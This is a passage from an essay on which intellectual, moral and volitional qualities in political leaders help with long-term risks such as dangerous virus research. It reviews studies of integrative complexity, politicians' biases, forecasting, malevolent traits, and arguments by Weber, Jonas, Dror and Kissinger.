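| "The experiments could show us which strains to watch for. On the other hand, one infected worker could start an outbreak." | 3 | Two considerations, not connected |
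| "The more we learn about these mutations, the sooner we can spot a dangerous strain, but the same results could help someone to make one. How much we publish should depend on how fast we could turn a warning into a vaccine." | 5 | A trade-off, and a condition that affects how to resolve it |

A statement that the experiments are absolutely safe, and that everyone agrees to fund them, would also score 1. Factual accuracy does not affect the score. Coders treat phrases such as "absolutely" and "on the other hand" as signs of a likely score, but the phrases do not determine it. Coders qualify once their scores correlate at 0.85 or more with an expert's. They then usually average the scores of at least five randomly chosen paragraphs for each person and period.

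A person's average score can change a lot, so papers from a single period can make someone seem a simpler thinker than they usually are. Robert E. Lee, the Confederate general in the American Civil War, scored 4.60 at the battle of Antietam in 1862 and 1.50 at Spotsylvania in 1864, when his army was short of men and supplies. After Lee decided to surrender, his score rose again and stayed high for the rest of his life.

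### Crises that ended in war or peace

In *Integrative Complexity of Communications in International Crises*, Suedfeld and Tetlock (1977) scored the complexity of diplomatic messages from five crises. Two ended in war, in 1914 and in Korea in 1950. Governments settled the other three peacefully: the Agadir crisis of 1911, when Germany challenged France over Morocco; the Berlin blockade of 1948; and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Leaders' messages were significantly less complex in the crises that ended in war. As the climax approached, complexity fell in 1914 and rose in 1962.

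Five crises are a very small sample, and the decision to fight could cause the drop in complexity rather than result from it. A government that has decided to fight has little reason to keep exploring alternatives in its messages. Other research that Suedfeld and colleagues review supports this reading. Before a surprise attack, complexity falls among the attacker's leaders but not among the victim's. A falling score may therefore be a useful warning to other governments, but it does not show that more complex thinkers would have kept the peace.

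The Cuban missile crisis can be studied more closely because records survive of what President John F. Kennedy's advisers said in private after they discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. Guttieri, Wallace and Suedfeld (1995), in *The Integrative Complexity of American Decision Makers in The Cuban Missile Crisis*, scored the advisers' statements from before, during and after the crisis. The group maintained moderate complexity even at the most dangerous moments. Complexity rose as they grasped how serious the problem was and weighed solutions, then fell as their options ran out. The "hawks", who wanted early military action, and the "doves", who wanted patience and diplomacy, did not differ significantly, although the doves should have scored higher if complex thinking led people towards peaceful choices.

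John and Robert Kennedy did not show the late decline. They knew of a secret agreement to withdraw American missiles from Turkey later in exchange for the Soviet withdrawal. According to Suedfeld and colleagues, the rest of the group did not know about it. The brothers may have coped better with stress. Or they may have kept weighing options because they still had one, in which case anyone with the same information might have done the same.

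Guttieri and colleagues also found that the group's private statements were significantly more complex than its public ones. This supports the worry that leaders fit their speeches to the audience, but Suedfeld and colleagues count two studies that found a gap between public and private statements and three that did not. They also argue that speeches written by others still reflect a leader's thinking, because leaders edit important speeches, set guidelines for them or hire people who think as they do. That is plausible for many presidents, but they acknowledge that officials write the speeches of Japanese prime ministers. Politicians also generally speak in simpler terms when they attack a government than when they run one, so a candidate's speeches are a poor guide to how that person would think in office.

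### Whether simple messages deter better

Bradford Morrison tested two opposite predictions on a much larger scale. Under what Morrison calls the strategic judgment hypothesis, complex thinkers avoid violence because they are better at finding arrangements that suit both sides. For instance, they can distinguish a rival's retaliation from new aggression, or use trade sanctions where others would send troops. Under the demonstration-of-resolve hypothesis, simple thinkers avoid violence because they look inflexible, which makes rivals more hesitant to challenge them.

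*The relationship between political leaders' integrative complexity and the use of violence* (Morrison, 2024) used software to score the complexity of 1.3 million paragraphs from 95 American, British and Russian or Soviet heads of government. The software made this scale possible but only approximates a trained coder's scoring. Morrison reports that lower complexity went with heavier reliance on violence, more hostility and more deaths on the leader's own side, which favours the strategic judgment hypothesis. Complexity was not a statistically significant predictor of who started the violence or of how successful the country was by the end of the crisis. Supporters of a tough, simple message care most about these two outcomes, so the study does not refute them.

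An earlier presentation of the work, Morrison's *The integrative complexity of the heads of government* (2023), analysed 142 crises between 1918 and 2019 and ranked each country's main response from 1 (words or inaction) to 4 (violence). A complexity score one point lower was associated with a response 0.81 steps more severe. But leaders' average scores in these crises ranged only from 1.29 to 2.58, so the difference between the simplest and the most complex leader corresponds to about one step. The link was no longer significant once Morrison controlled for how grave the threat was and whether the crisis began with violence. Complexity was lower in crises that began violently, perhaps because leaders whose country has just been attacked tend both to speak simply and to retaliate.

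The extreme cases also show that a mild response is not always a good one. The lowest score was for the United States in the Gulf of Tonkin crisis of 1964, which led to its full-scale war in Vietnam. Britain scored highest in 1936, when it did nothing to stop Hitler from sending troops into the demilitarised Rhineland, and scored high again in the Munich crisis of 1938. Suedfeld and colleagues note that Hitler outmanoeuvred Neville Chamberlain at Munich although Chamberlain's thinking was more complex. Winston Churchill's view of Nazi Germany as a gangster state that understood only force was much simpler than Chamberlain's and more accurate.

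Leaders may need to think through a technological threat in all its complexity but sometimes speak about it in simple terms. If a government catches a rival secretly developing an engineered virus, naming a single consequence may deter the rival better than discussing both sides' legitimate interests. The government still has to work out in private which consequence the rival would believe and what other countries would do next.

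### Complexity and compromise with slavery

A 1994 study of the American slavery debate by Tetlock, Armor and Peterson raises a moral objection to valuing complex thinking in leaders. It compared the arguments of politicians before the Civil War. Moderates who opposed slavery but also wanted to keep the country together showed more complex thinking than either radical abolitionists or defenders of slavery, probably because they had to balance two values. An abolitionist who was willing to accept civil war or the break-up of the country to end slavery had no such conflict.

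The moderates correctly predicted that abolition might lead to a terrible war, and they were willing to leave millions of people enslaved to avoid it. Most people now think the abolitionists were right, even though their reasoning would have scored low on complexity. Suedfeld and colleagues conclude more generally that complexity is unrelated to morality or to whether the final decision was correct.

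This limits how much voters should value complex thinking. Somebody who says that no government may ever build a biological weapon, whatever its enemies do, would score 1 for complexity and might well be right. Complexity is useful when several considerations deserve weight, as with the bird flu experiments, but a leader needs other qualities to recognise when a consideration deserves none.

### How serving politicians decide

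Speeches can only hint at how a leader makes decisions. Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, observed politicians' choices directly by giving four tasks to serving members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel. They gave the same tasks to ordinary citizens in an online survey. The fourth measures time discounting, and the other three test for well-known biases:

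- Sunk costs: continuing with something because of what it has already cost.
- Status quo bias: preferring an option because it is the current one.
- Framing: choosing differently when somebody describes the same outcomes as losses instead of gains.

The last column of the table shows how these tendencies could affect a hypothetical programme in which a government has, for five years, collected viruses from wild animals and tested which ones could infect people. The programme has produced fewer warnings than its managers promised, and inspectors want safer laboratories.

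| Task | Politicians | Citizens | Possible effect on the virus programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs: share voting to extend a struggling programme | 84% | 71% | Ministers pay for a sixth year because stopping would mean that the first five were wasted |
| Status quo: share choosing the plan labelled as current | 67% | 64% | Ministers keep a programme that they would reject if somebody proposed it today |
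| Framing: share choosing the gamble when the wording is about gains, then losses | 41%, then 80% | 36%, then 71% | Ministers approve riskier experiments when officials talk about deaths instead of lives saved |
| Time discounting: average sum needed to wait two years instead of taking $10 million in six months | $14.3 million | $14.6 million | Ministers pay for quick results and put off laboratory repairs |

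The sunk-cost task, which 382 politicians and 4,415 citizens completed, showed the clearest difference between the two groups. In its scenario, the government had lent $500 million to small businesses and recovered either $450 million or $300 million. Officials wanted another $100 million, which they predicted would recover both the shortfall and the new money. Politicians were more willing to provide it, which Sheffer and colleagues interpret as a stronger attachment to sunk costs.

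The wording allows another explanation. On the officials' figures, a further $100 million would bring back $150 million or $300 million, so someone who ignored past spending could sensibly vote yes. Attachment to sunk costs should also make people more willing to continue when more money is at stake. Politicians' support was slightly lower with the larger shortfall, at 81% against 86%, though chance could explain that gap. Politicians may trust officials' predictions more than citizens do. That could be just as harmful to the virus programme, whose managers have already promised too much, but the remedy would be independent forecasts rather than politicians who are better at ignoring past spending.

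In the status quo task, 377 politicians and 4,375 citizens chose between two economic plans. One offered 3% growth with a 3% deficit and the other 5% growth with a 5% deficit, and the researchers varied which one they described as the current policy. Without any bias, about half of each group would choose the current policy on average. Both groups chose it more often than that, but the three-point difference between them is too small to be evidence that politicians are more biased.

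The framing task was a version of a famous puzzle in which a disease threatens 600 people. One programme would save 200 for certain, and the other has a one in three chance of saving everyone and a two in three chance of saving no one. Most people take the certain option. When the same options are described as 400 certain deaths or a two in three chance of 600 deaths, most people gamble. Changing the wording from gains to losses raised the share who gambled by 39 percentage points among 154 politicians and 35 points among 1,557 citizens, so the wording affected both groups about equally.

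The discounting result is the most relevant to long-term threats. People chose between $10 million for a community centre in six months and a larger sum in two years. A lower average in the table means more patience, so the politicians were very slightly more patient than the citizens, but the margins of error overlap. The direction also varied by country. Canadian politicians were more patient than Canadian citizens, Israeli politicians were less patient than Israeli citizens, and in Belgium the averages were identical. According to the *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*, these figures come from 211 politicians and 1,538 citizens, after the researchers excluded people who gave inconsistent answers. Mentioning an election raised the politicians' average from $14.0 million to $14.65 million, but the increase was not statistically significant. In Good Authority's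 *This fallacy helps explain why Republicans have pursued such unpopular policies* (2018), Sheffer and Loewen told general readers that politicians discount the future at least as steeply as citizens, especially with an election coming, which is a stronger claim than their averages support.

Both groups were very impatient, though. Asking for $14.3 million instead of $10 million for an extra wait of a year and a half implies a yearly discount rate of

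(14.3 / 10)^(1/1.5) − 1 ≈ 27%

At that rate, the $100 billion of losses 15 years away in the earlier example of Bush's flu plan would count for less than $3 billion, so the $7.1 billion plan would look like a waste. The rate is probably too high for such long delays. Participants could choose only from a short list of sums and may have doubted that the later money would arrive, and people tend to discount less steeply over longer periods. Still, the result gives no reason to think that politicians are unusually short-sighted. If they neglect distant threats more than citizens would, their office is a more likely cause than their character.

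These tendencies do not always make a country less safe. Once a government has set up a stockpile or a laboratory inspectorate, a bias towards existing policy helps to protect it. The tendencies are most dangerous to new safeguards, which have to replace something familiar.

### Forecasting and its limits

Philip Tetlock has tested forecasting skill more thoroughly than anyone else. For *Expert Political Judgment*, a project that ran for almost 20 years, he asked specialists to give probabilities to three possible outcomes of events such as an election. They found it hard to beat experts from other fields, or a simple rule that assumed past rates of change would continue. Specialists who drew on many ideas and often doubted themselves did better than those who explained everything with one big theory. This is some of the best evidence that open-mindedness helps, although the comparison was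 between groups of advisers, not political leaders, who face pressure to sound certain.

Most of those forecasts looked no more than five years ahead. Evidence about longer periods is scarce, partly because a proper experiment would take at least ten years to produce results, as Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains. Tetlock had asked a few long-range questions in 1988 and 1997, and by 2022 the answers could be checked. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, found that specialists were better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons over 5, 10 and 25 years, but no better at predicting changes to national borders.

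The nuclear result is encouraging because it concerns a dangerous technology over a relevant timescale. But Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that the study had small samples, a crude definition of expertise and forecasters with little time to think. The result also depended on a few events. The specialists' advantage grew when the researchers rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired the bomb before 2022, and disappeared when they assumed a nuclear war in the same period.

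Long-term forecasting also requires arithmetic that people often get wrong. If a disaster has the same independent probability *f* each year, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* years is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*

A 1% yearly risk of nuclear war comes to about 5% over a five-year term, 22% over 25 years and 63% over a century. Some people add up the yearly figures and conclude that war is certain within 100 years. Others average them and conclude that the risk for the whole century is still 1%. A leader who makes the averaging mistake could dismiss a serious danger even with an accurate yearly estimate.

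No formula can supply *f* for something that has never happened. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose subjects with known causes and a record of slow change, such as the spread of nuclear weapons. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, their reply to commentators, endorses the political scientist Daniel Treisman's suggestion that long-range forecasting works when the underlying causes are regular. An engineered pandemic or an AI system that escapes human control has no comparable record, and a new technology may change the underlying causes, for example by letting a small group do what once required a state. Leaders can still ask for forecasts of nearer events, such as how many laboratories will be able to build a given virus in three years, and see which advisers get them right, but nobody has shown that the same advisers would be right about the disaster itself.

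### Scientific literacy and intellect

When there is no track record, a leader has to judge the specialists' reasoning, and this is the best argument for scientific literacy. It helps a president to understand that a model's output depends on its assumptions, that the absence of accidents in a small sample proves little, and that scientists may agree about a mechanism but disagree about how likely it is to matter. This does not require technical skills such as knowing how to grow a virus.

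There is little direct evidence that scientifically literate leaders make better decisions. The science-trained Brazilian mayors are the closest test, but there were too few of them to settle the question. Dror treats scientific literacy as a minimum requirement, which seems right because it can prevent crude mistakes but doesn't supply the other qualities. It also carries a risk of overconfidence. Tetlock's specialists had little advantage even in their own fields, so a leader with a physics degree may feel more confident about viruses or treaties without necessarily having better judgment about them.

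Simonton (2006), in *Presidential IQ, openness, intellectual brilliance, and leadership*, estimated the IQs of 42 US presidents and found that those with higher estimates tended to receive better performance ratings. According to Scientific American's *How Smart Should the President Be?*, the estimates ranged from 118 to 165, and their relationship with rated greatness was linear, with no sign that ratings fell at the highest IQs.

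The scores are much less reliable than they look. Earlier researchers had estimated IQs for only 8 of the presidents, and had rated 39 for intellectual brilliance and 32 for openness to experience. Simonton filled the gaps statistically. The resulting figures for a single president vary widely. For Warren Harding, the History News Network gives a range of 107.8 to 139.9. Hindsight may also have biased the ratings of brilliance. Nor do the scores always match achievement. John Quincy Adams had the highest estimate but lost office after one term, while Ulysses S. Grant, who had the lowest, had won the Civil War as a general.

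For long-horizon risk, the performance ratings are an even bigger problem than the IQ estimates. In earlier work, Simonton found that experts tend to rate presidents more highly the more years they led the country in war. A president who prevented a war or a pandemic would gain little in such ratings, so their correlation with intellect cannot show whether more intelligent presidents are better at prevention.

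## Moral qualities: responsibility, care for the future and the absence of malevolence

A leader can judge a danger accurately and still do nothing about it. Suppose the prime minister deciding on the bird flu experiments correctly believes that the virus has a 1% chance of escaping, most likely ten years after she retires. How much this should trouble her depends on whose lives she counts and what she thinks she is allowed to do to protect them. These are moral questions that better forecasting would not settle.

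### Weber on responsibility

In *Politics as a Vocation*, a lecture from January 1919, Max Weber named three qualities a politician needs: passion, a sense of responsibility and judgment. Passion, for Weber, is devotion to a cause rather than mere excitement. Responsibility is answering for what one does in the cause's name. Judgment is the ability to take in facts calmly and keep some distance from people and events. Weber thought vanity was the great threat to these qualities, because a vain politician cares more about the impression he makes than about the results.

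Weber also contrasted an ethic of conviction with an ethic of responsibility. Under an ethic of conviction, people do what they believe is right and leave the outcome to God, or blame the world if it turns out badly. Under an ethic of responsibility, they answer for the foreseeable results of their actions, including the results of other people's predictable faults. A minister who believes that nobody should work on dangerous viruses, and who follows only his convictions, would close his country's vaccine laboratory and blame a hostile state if it later attacked with an engineered virus. Under an ethic of responsibility, he would first ask whether the hostile state was likely to attack.

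Weber still wanted politicians to have convictions. He admired the mature person who feels the full weight of their actions' consequences and at some point still says, like Martin Luther, "Here I stand; I can do no other." But his account covers only results that a politician can foresee, and he was thinking mainly of war and revolution, whose results appear within a few years.

### Jonas and the worse forecast

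The philosopher Hans Jonas extended responsibility to future generations in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979. He argued that earlier moral thinkers dealt mostly with neighbours and contemporaries because people had little power to harm anyone else. Modern technology gives people power over those who will live centuries from now, and responsibility grows with power. Jonas compared this responsibility to a parent's duty to a newborn, who cannot bargain or return the care. One objection is that people who do not exist cannot have claims on anyone. Jonas replied that our duty is to ensure that human beings will exist and live recognisably human lives, and that this duty does not depend on the claims of individuals.

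He concluded from this that when forecasts of a technology's effects conflict, leaders should give more weight to the worse one. His two main reasons were that the effects may be too large and fast for anyone to correct, and that nobody has the right to gamble with everything other people have.

The rule is harder to apply when delay also kills people. A gene drive is a genetic change that nearly all of an animal's offspring inherit, so it can spread through a wild population. Researchers have used one to wipe out caged populations of a mosquito that carries malaria, a disease that kills roughly 600,000 people a year. Suppose that releasing the mosquitoes would prevent half of those deaths, and that a government is considering five more years of safety trials. Waiting would cost 1.5 million lives. Suppose also that the worst ecological outcome would kill 10 million people through famine,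 and that the trials would reveal the danger in time. If *p* is the probability of that outcome, waiting saves more lives on average when

*p* × 10 million > 1.5 million

or when *p* is above 15%. A leader who gives the famine three times its normal weight would wait at anything above 5%. But 1.5 million deaths from malaria is a terrible forecast too, and a much more certain one. If the leader triples both figures, the threshold goes back to 15%.

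Jonas could answer that his rule is meant for gambles with the survival of humanity, which malaria does not threaten. That answer works for a technology that offers comfort or profit at some risk of extinction, but it does not settle the bird flu experiments, which might cause a catastrophic pandemic or help prevent one. Since either choice could end in catastrophe, the prime minister has to go back to estimating the odds. The rule is still a useful reminder to consider the worst case, as long as she also considers the worst case of doing nothing.

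### Care for the future

Care for the future, as a trait, is a stable disposition to give weight to the interests of people who are not yet born. It differs from patience. Suppose that a harm *t* years away would kill *A* people who are alive today and *U* people who are not yet born. A leader's concern about it could be written as

(*A* + *cU*) / (1 + *r*)^*t*

where *r* is the discount rate and *c* is the weight given to someone unborn, from 0 for none to 1 for full weight. Consider a pandemic 40 years from now that would kill 600,000 people alive today and 400,000 born later. A perfectly patient leader who ignores the unborn counts 600,000 deaths. A leader who gives them full weight but discounts at 3% a year counts only about 307,000. For a harm 120 years away, almost every victim is unborn, and patience without care for the future would count for nothing.

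General benevolence does not ensure care for the future. A kind minister might take money from a vaccine stockpile to treat a sick child whose parents came to the office, and never think about the people the stockpile would have saved. Care for the future without benevolence is more dangerous. *What is malevolence?*, an essay that David Althaus co-wrote, points out that Stalin probably had strongly malevolent traits, yet repeatedly risked prison and death for communism, which promised a better world to later generations. Care for the future is therefore a virtue in a leader only if it comes with ordinary decency towards people alive now.

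Psychologists use questionnaires to measure a related trait, generativity, which is concern for guiding and providing for the next generation. But presidents and prime ministers do not usually fill them in, so there is little direct evidence about how much leaders care about the future or whether this concern affects what they do.

### Whose interests politicians count

In *Politicians' Social Welfare Criteria*, Ambuehl, Blesse and colleagues (2023) tested how politicians weigh the interests of people alive today. They invited all 2,588 members of Germany's federal and state parliaments to an anonymous experiment, and 423 took part. Each politician might be deciding for five real citizens, who had ranked three political foundations by which they most wanted to receive €30. The researchers hid the foundations' names so that politicians could not choose their own favourite.

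In one case, three citizens ranked foundation A first and B second, while the other two ranked B first and A last. A would win a majority vote, but about three quarters of the politicians chose B, which nobody had ranked last. If a politician gives 1 point for a citizen's first choice, *s* points for the second and none for the last, A gets 3 points and B gets 2 + 3*s*, so B wins if *s* is more than 1/3. In another case, four citizens ranked A first, one ranked it last, and all five ranked B second. Here B wins only if *s* is more than 4/5, and a quarter of the politicians still chose it. Most politicians cared more about sparing people their worst outcome than about giving them their favourite. The general public's choices did not differ significantly from the politicians'.

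In a second task, the politicians decided which payment options a citizen could choose from. The options might include €4 now and €2 in six months, or nothing now and €16 in six months. More than half of the politicians removed the option that paid the most immediately, and members of the public removed such options slightly more often.

These results fit the earlier finding that politicians and citizens discount the future at similar rates. In private, legislators seem to want much the same things for people as everyone else does. But Ambuehl and colleagues did not test concern for people not yet born. Everyone affected was already of voting age, the longest delay was seven months, and the sums were small. Over longer periods, a dislike of bad outcomes could lead a legislator either to protect the victims of a future pandemic or to spare today's taxpayers and patients the burden of protecting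 them.

### What malevolence is

A leader who actively wants to harm people, or does not mind doing so, is a different problem from one who simply forgets the unborn. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, describe malevolence using four traits that psychologists call the "dark tetrad":

- Machiavellianism: manipulating and deceiving people for one's own ends, with little regard for morality
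- Narcissism: an inflated sense of one's own importance and a strong need for admiration
- Psychopathy: callousness and lack of guilt, often with boldness and impulsiveness
- Sadism: taking pleasure in other people's suffering

The four traits tend to occur together, and most people have them to a small degree. *What is malevolence?* defines malevolence more broadly, as a tendency to disvalue other people's well-being or fail to value it. This definition seems more useful for technological risk, because a president who does not care whether laboratory workers follow safety rules could cause as many deaths as one who enjoys cruelty.

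Althaus and Baumann argue that malevolent people are especially likely to seek power and sometimes have an advantage in getting it. Hitler, Stalin and Mao show how much harm they can do. Malevolent leaders also tend to take more risks and make more threats, which is dangerous when they control nuclear weapons or are racing to build advanced AI. In the worst case, a dictator could use such technology to stay in power permanently. Althaus and Baumann therefore want to keep malevolent people out of high office, for example by screening candidates.

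They call the evidence that malevolent leaders worsen the broader causes of catastrophe, such as war and extremism, "fairly weak", and they acknowledge that historians may look harder for malevolence in leaders who did great harm. Some of their better evidence comes from a study of US presidents by Gallagher and Allen, which found that presidents who scored higher on altruism were less likely to use military force.

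Malevolence can also be hard to recognise. Impulsive psychopaths often end up in prison, where researchers can study them, but Althaus and Baumann worry more about people with enough self-control to hide their malevolence. After dealing with Stalin, for example, Harry Truman said, "I got the impression Stalin would stand by his agreements."

### Whether ideology and institutions matter more

The main alternative explanation is that atrocities come from ideologies and political systems. A revolution may bring ruthless people to the top because anyone unwilling to betray a friend loses, and absolute power may then make them worse. On this view, removing one malevolent leader would only make room for another.

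Althaus and Baumann reply that leaders with the same ideology behaved very differently. Khrushchev and Gorbachev were communists like Stalin but did much less harm. This suggests that personality matters, but the comparison is imperfect because Stalin had already destroyed most opposition before they took power.

Althaus's later work gives more weight to ideology. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay he posted in February 2026, defines fanaticism as a combination of absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means. It identifies fanaticism as a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. It estimates that fanatics were responsible for 69% of deaths from mass violence in that period, totalitarian regimes for 60% and democracies for less than 3%. These categories overlap, and the essay acknowledges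 that many of the classifications are uncertain.

The figures are a strong argument for democracy, but they don't separate the effects of a leader's character from those of the political system, because totalitarian regimes also gave one person the most freedom to act on their character. This fits the finding that changes of leader affect economic growth mainly in autocracies. Malevolence is therefore probably most dangerous where nobody can stop the leader.

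Althaus and Baumann accepted in 2020 that ideologies plausibly did much more harm than individual personalities. They concentrated on personality because tens of millions of people already work against extremism or for the rule of law, while very few work on keeping malevolent people out of power. That could be a good reason to do more about malevolence even if it causes less harm.

Neither fanaticism nor sadism explains every technological danger. The 2026 figures leave out accidental famines and pandemics, and a virus can escape because an inspector was badly trained.

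### Bold and narcissistic presidents

Two studies of the 42 US presidents from George Washington to George W. Bush suggest that malevolent traits are not purely harmful, so voters do not have a simple reason to avoid them. Both studies used personality questionnaires from 121 biographers and other experts, who rated each president as he was in the five years before taking office. The researchers calculated trait scores from the answers and compared them with separate surveys of presidential performance.

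*The Double-Edged Sword of Grandiose Narcissism* (Watts, Smith and colleagues, 2013) covers the flamboyant, domineering kind of narcissism, on which Lyndon Johnson, Theodore Roosevelt and Andrew Jackson scored highest. *Fearless Dominance and the U.S. Presidency* (Lilienfeld, Waldman and colleagues, 2012) covers two sets of traits linked to psychopathy. Fearless dominance means boldness, charm and freedom from anxiety, and impulsive antisociality means selfishness, manipulation and poor self-control. The table gives the share of the variation in each outcome associated with each trait. A dash means that the link was not statistically significant.

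| Outcome | Grandiose narcissism | Fearless dominance | Impulsive antisociality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall greatness | 2.7% | 4.3% | – |
| Persuading the public | 2.7% | 6.4% | – |
| Handling crises | 2.4% | 4.4% | – |
| Willingness to take risks | 4.5% | 5.4% | 2.9% |
| Unethical behaviour | 11.3% | – | 17.2% (tolerating it in subordinates) |

The links with good performance are small, and presidents get little credit for prevention in these ratings too. The figures for unethical behaviour are larger, but may be inflated because the same experts judged both the personality and the behaviour. Narcissism also accounted for 23% of the variation in impeachment proceedings, but only three of these presidents were impeached or came close.

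Watts and colleagues also found which parts of narcissism were linked to which results. When they controlled for extraversion (how outgoing and assertive a president was), nearly all of narcissism's links with good performance disappeared. When they controlled for agreeableness, which includes modesty and consideration for others, the links with bad behaviour disappeared instead. This suggests that voters do not have to accept a narcissist to get a persuasive president, and could look for someone who is both outgoing and considerate.

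Fearless dominance went with better performance ratings and had no significant link to unethical behaviour, and psychologists disagree about whether it belongs in psychopathy at all. But freedom from anxiety may be less useful against a slow danger than in a sudden crisis. Jonas thought people had to make themselves feel fear on behalf of future generations, because a distant threat does not frighten anyone by itself. A president who stays calm during a missile crisis might also stay calm when a scientist warns about a virus that could escape in ten years. The performance ratings cannot show whether fearless presidents neglect such warnings.

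### Dror's code of ethics

Dror proposed a code of ethics that requires much more of political leaders than the absence of malevolence. Under this code, leaders should treat politics as a calling centred on preventing mass slaughter and other forms of "Hell on Earth". They should put humanity's interests above the state's, watch themselves for signs of corruption, and keep family and friends from interfering. They should also choose advisers who will argue with them, learn from critics without hostility, and show shame when they fail.

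One clause sits uneasily with the rest. To win and keep the power that their mission requires, Dror writes, leaders have "no choice" but to follow a "public interest version of Machiavellianism". They must keep it to a minimum and take care not to enjoy it. Together with Dror's willingness to let leaders hide their gambles, this amounts to a case for deceiving the public, which can be set out as follows:

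1. Preventing a catastrophe for humanity matters more than a leader's ordinary duties, including honesty.
2. Only leaders who hold power can prevent it.
3. Winning and keeping power, or using it well, sometimes requires deception.
4. Leaders can tell when deception is necessary and stop there.

Most people would accept that a lie is justified if it is the only way to save millions of lives. A good example of useful deception is the Kennedy administration's denial of its secret deal over the missiles in Turkey, because the secrecy probably made it easier to end the Cuban crisis peacefully. But the denial also left Americans with the false impression that firmness alone had worked, which was a bad lesson for later crises. Dror's clause also goes further than this example, because Kennedy was hiding a concession made to settle an immediate danger, while the clause also covers what leaders do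 to get into office and stay there.

The weakest premise is that leaders can tell when deception is necessary. The leader who decides whether to lie also gains from the lie, and the public cannot object to a lie it does not know about. Dror relies on the leader's conscience and on confidential advice from people the leader chose, but neither is much protection against a leader who is good at self-deception. Voters would also find it very hard to tell a leader who follows Dror's code from an ordinary Machiavellian, since the two behave alike and differ only in their motives.

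Deception can also backfire. A government that wants people to accept vaccines or pay for a stockpile needs them to believe its warnings, and it may lose their trust for years if they discover it lied about an earlier risk.

### The leader with a mission

A more basic objection is that a leader who feels called to save humanity, and free to deceive people for its sake, is the kind of leader to fear. According to *What is malevolence?*, narcissists often sincerely believe that only they can save the world and that anyone who disagrees is stupid or immoral. Such a person could read Dror's code and feel that it described them perfectly, and might especially welcome the "absolute duty" to "act against evil politicians and get rid of them".

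Dror knew of this danger and listed "true believers" among the worst threats to humanity. A leader who really learned from critics and admitted mistakes would not be a fanatic. People can also hold strong convictions without being fanatics. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* gives the example of Martin Luther King Jr., who held radical views for his time but stayed open to evidence, worked with people of other races and rejected violence. But the parts of Dror's code that call for humility depend on the leader's goodwill, while the clause on Machiavellianism helps the leader escape everyone else's control.

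Weber saw the same danger in 1919. He observed that people who had just been preaching love against violence would suddenly call for one last act of force to end all violence. Weber thought only someone who had already faced the consequences of their actions had the right to say Luther's "Here I stand". Dror's code also uses the phrase, but as a principle to guide leaders whenever critical issues are at stake.

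Jonas was also tempted by deception. He doubted that democracies would accept the sacrifices that future generations needed, and wondered whether governments might have to fall back on Plato's "noble lie", a falsehood that rulers tell for the public's good. That two thinkers so concerned about the future both considered it shows how easily care for future generations can turn into disregard for people alive today.

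Governments can keep dangerous information secret without lying. If the bird flu experiments went ahead, the prime minister could refuse to publish the mutations that make the virus spread, say openly that she was withholding them, and let a cross-party committee of legislators check her reasons. She would have much less excuse for telling the public that the experiments were safe when her own advisers had put the chance of an escape at 1%.

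## Qualities of will: courage, persistence and restraint

Two ministers in neighbouring countries read similar inspection reports on their bird flu laboratories. Both put the yearly chance of an escape at 1%, care equally about the people it would kill, and discount the future at the same rate. Both conclude that their laboratory should close for a year of repairs, and sincerely believe that this matters more than their own careers. The first signs the order, although the laboratory is the biggest employer in a district her party needs to win, while the second delays the decision by asking for another report.

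An economist might reply that the second minister evidently cares more about his job, so the two cannot have the same values. To test this, suppose an aide mistakenly sends out the order with the second minister's signature, and it cannot be recalled. He will now suffer the same political damage as the first minister. If he is horrified, the economist is right, but if he is relieved, he already thought the order was worth the damage and lacked the quality of will needed to issue it.

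### Courage, persistence, restraint and patience

Political courage is accepting a personal loss, such as that of office or friends, for the sake of a judgment. Persistence is keeping to a judgment after attention has moved on. The first minister will need it in month eight, when the newspapers have stopped covering the inspection and the builders want more money. A persistent minister would still drop the repairs if new tests showed that the laboratory was safe, whereas a stubborn one would carry on because the walls were already half built.

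Restraint means choosing not to take an available advantage. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union. He also had practical reasons, since the United States had nuclear weapons and did not want poorer countries to acquire a cheap substitute. Restraint by one side does not guarantee restraint by the other. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly expanded its programme.

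Patience concerns only the weight a person gives to later outcomes, which is set by the rate *r* in the discounting formula. A leader may care as much about a pandemic in ten years as about one next week and still be too frightened of his party to prepare for either, while an impatient leader may risk her career to stop an attack expected on Friday. Patience makes persistence easier, because the reward for finishing a long project still seems worth having. But people also persist out of pride or habit, and a leader may refuse to build a terrible weapon because he thinks it wrong, without considering the long run.

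### The problem of conjecture

In an unpublished paper of 1963, when he was still a Harvard professor, Henry Kissinger explained why acting early on a threat takes courage. Niall Ferguson quotes the main passage in *The Meaning of Kissinger*. A leader can choose the assessment that demands the least effort, and may later suffer heavily for being wrong. Or the leader can act on a guess, in which case "he will never be able to prove that his effort was necessary". Kissinger called this the problem of conjecture. If the democracies had moved against Hitler in 1936, he argued, nobody would know today whether Hitler had been a maniac or a misunderstood nationalist with limited aims.

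The table shows what the public sees in each case, assuming that early action works.

| | The threat is real | The threat is not real |
|---|---|---|
| **The leader acts** | Expense and no disaster | Expense and no disaster |
| **The leader waits** | A disaster that the leader did nothing to prevent | No expense and no disaster |

The two cells in the top row are identical, so people cannot tell a successful leader from one who wasted the money. A leader who waits, as Kissinger put it, "may be lucky or he may be unlucky", so waiting at least offers a chance of looking wise.

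Kissinger, in *Central Issues of American Foreign Policy*, added in 1968 that the problem gets worse with time. The longer a country stays at peace, the more support there is for people who say that it never needed its defences. A little arithmetic shows that these doubters need not be foolish. Suppose that the public thinks there is a 20% chance that an enemy is real, that a real enemy would attack every year, and that the country's defences stop 90% of attacks. After ten quiet years, the reasonable estimate of the chance that the enemy exists is

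(0.2 × 0.9^10) / (0.2 × 0.9^10 + 0.8) ≈ 8%

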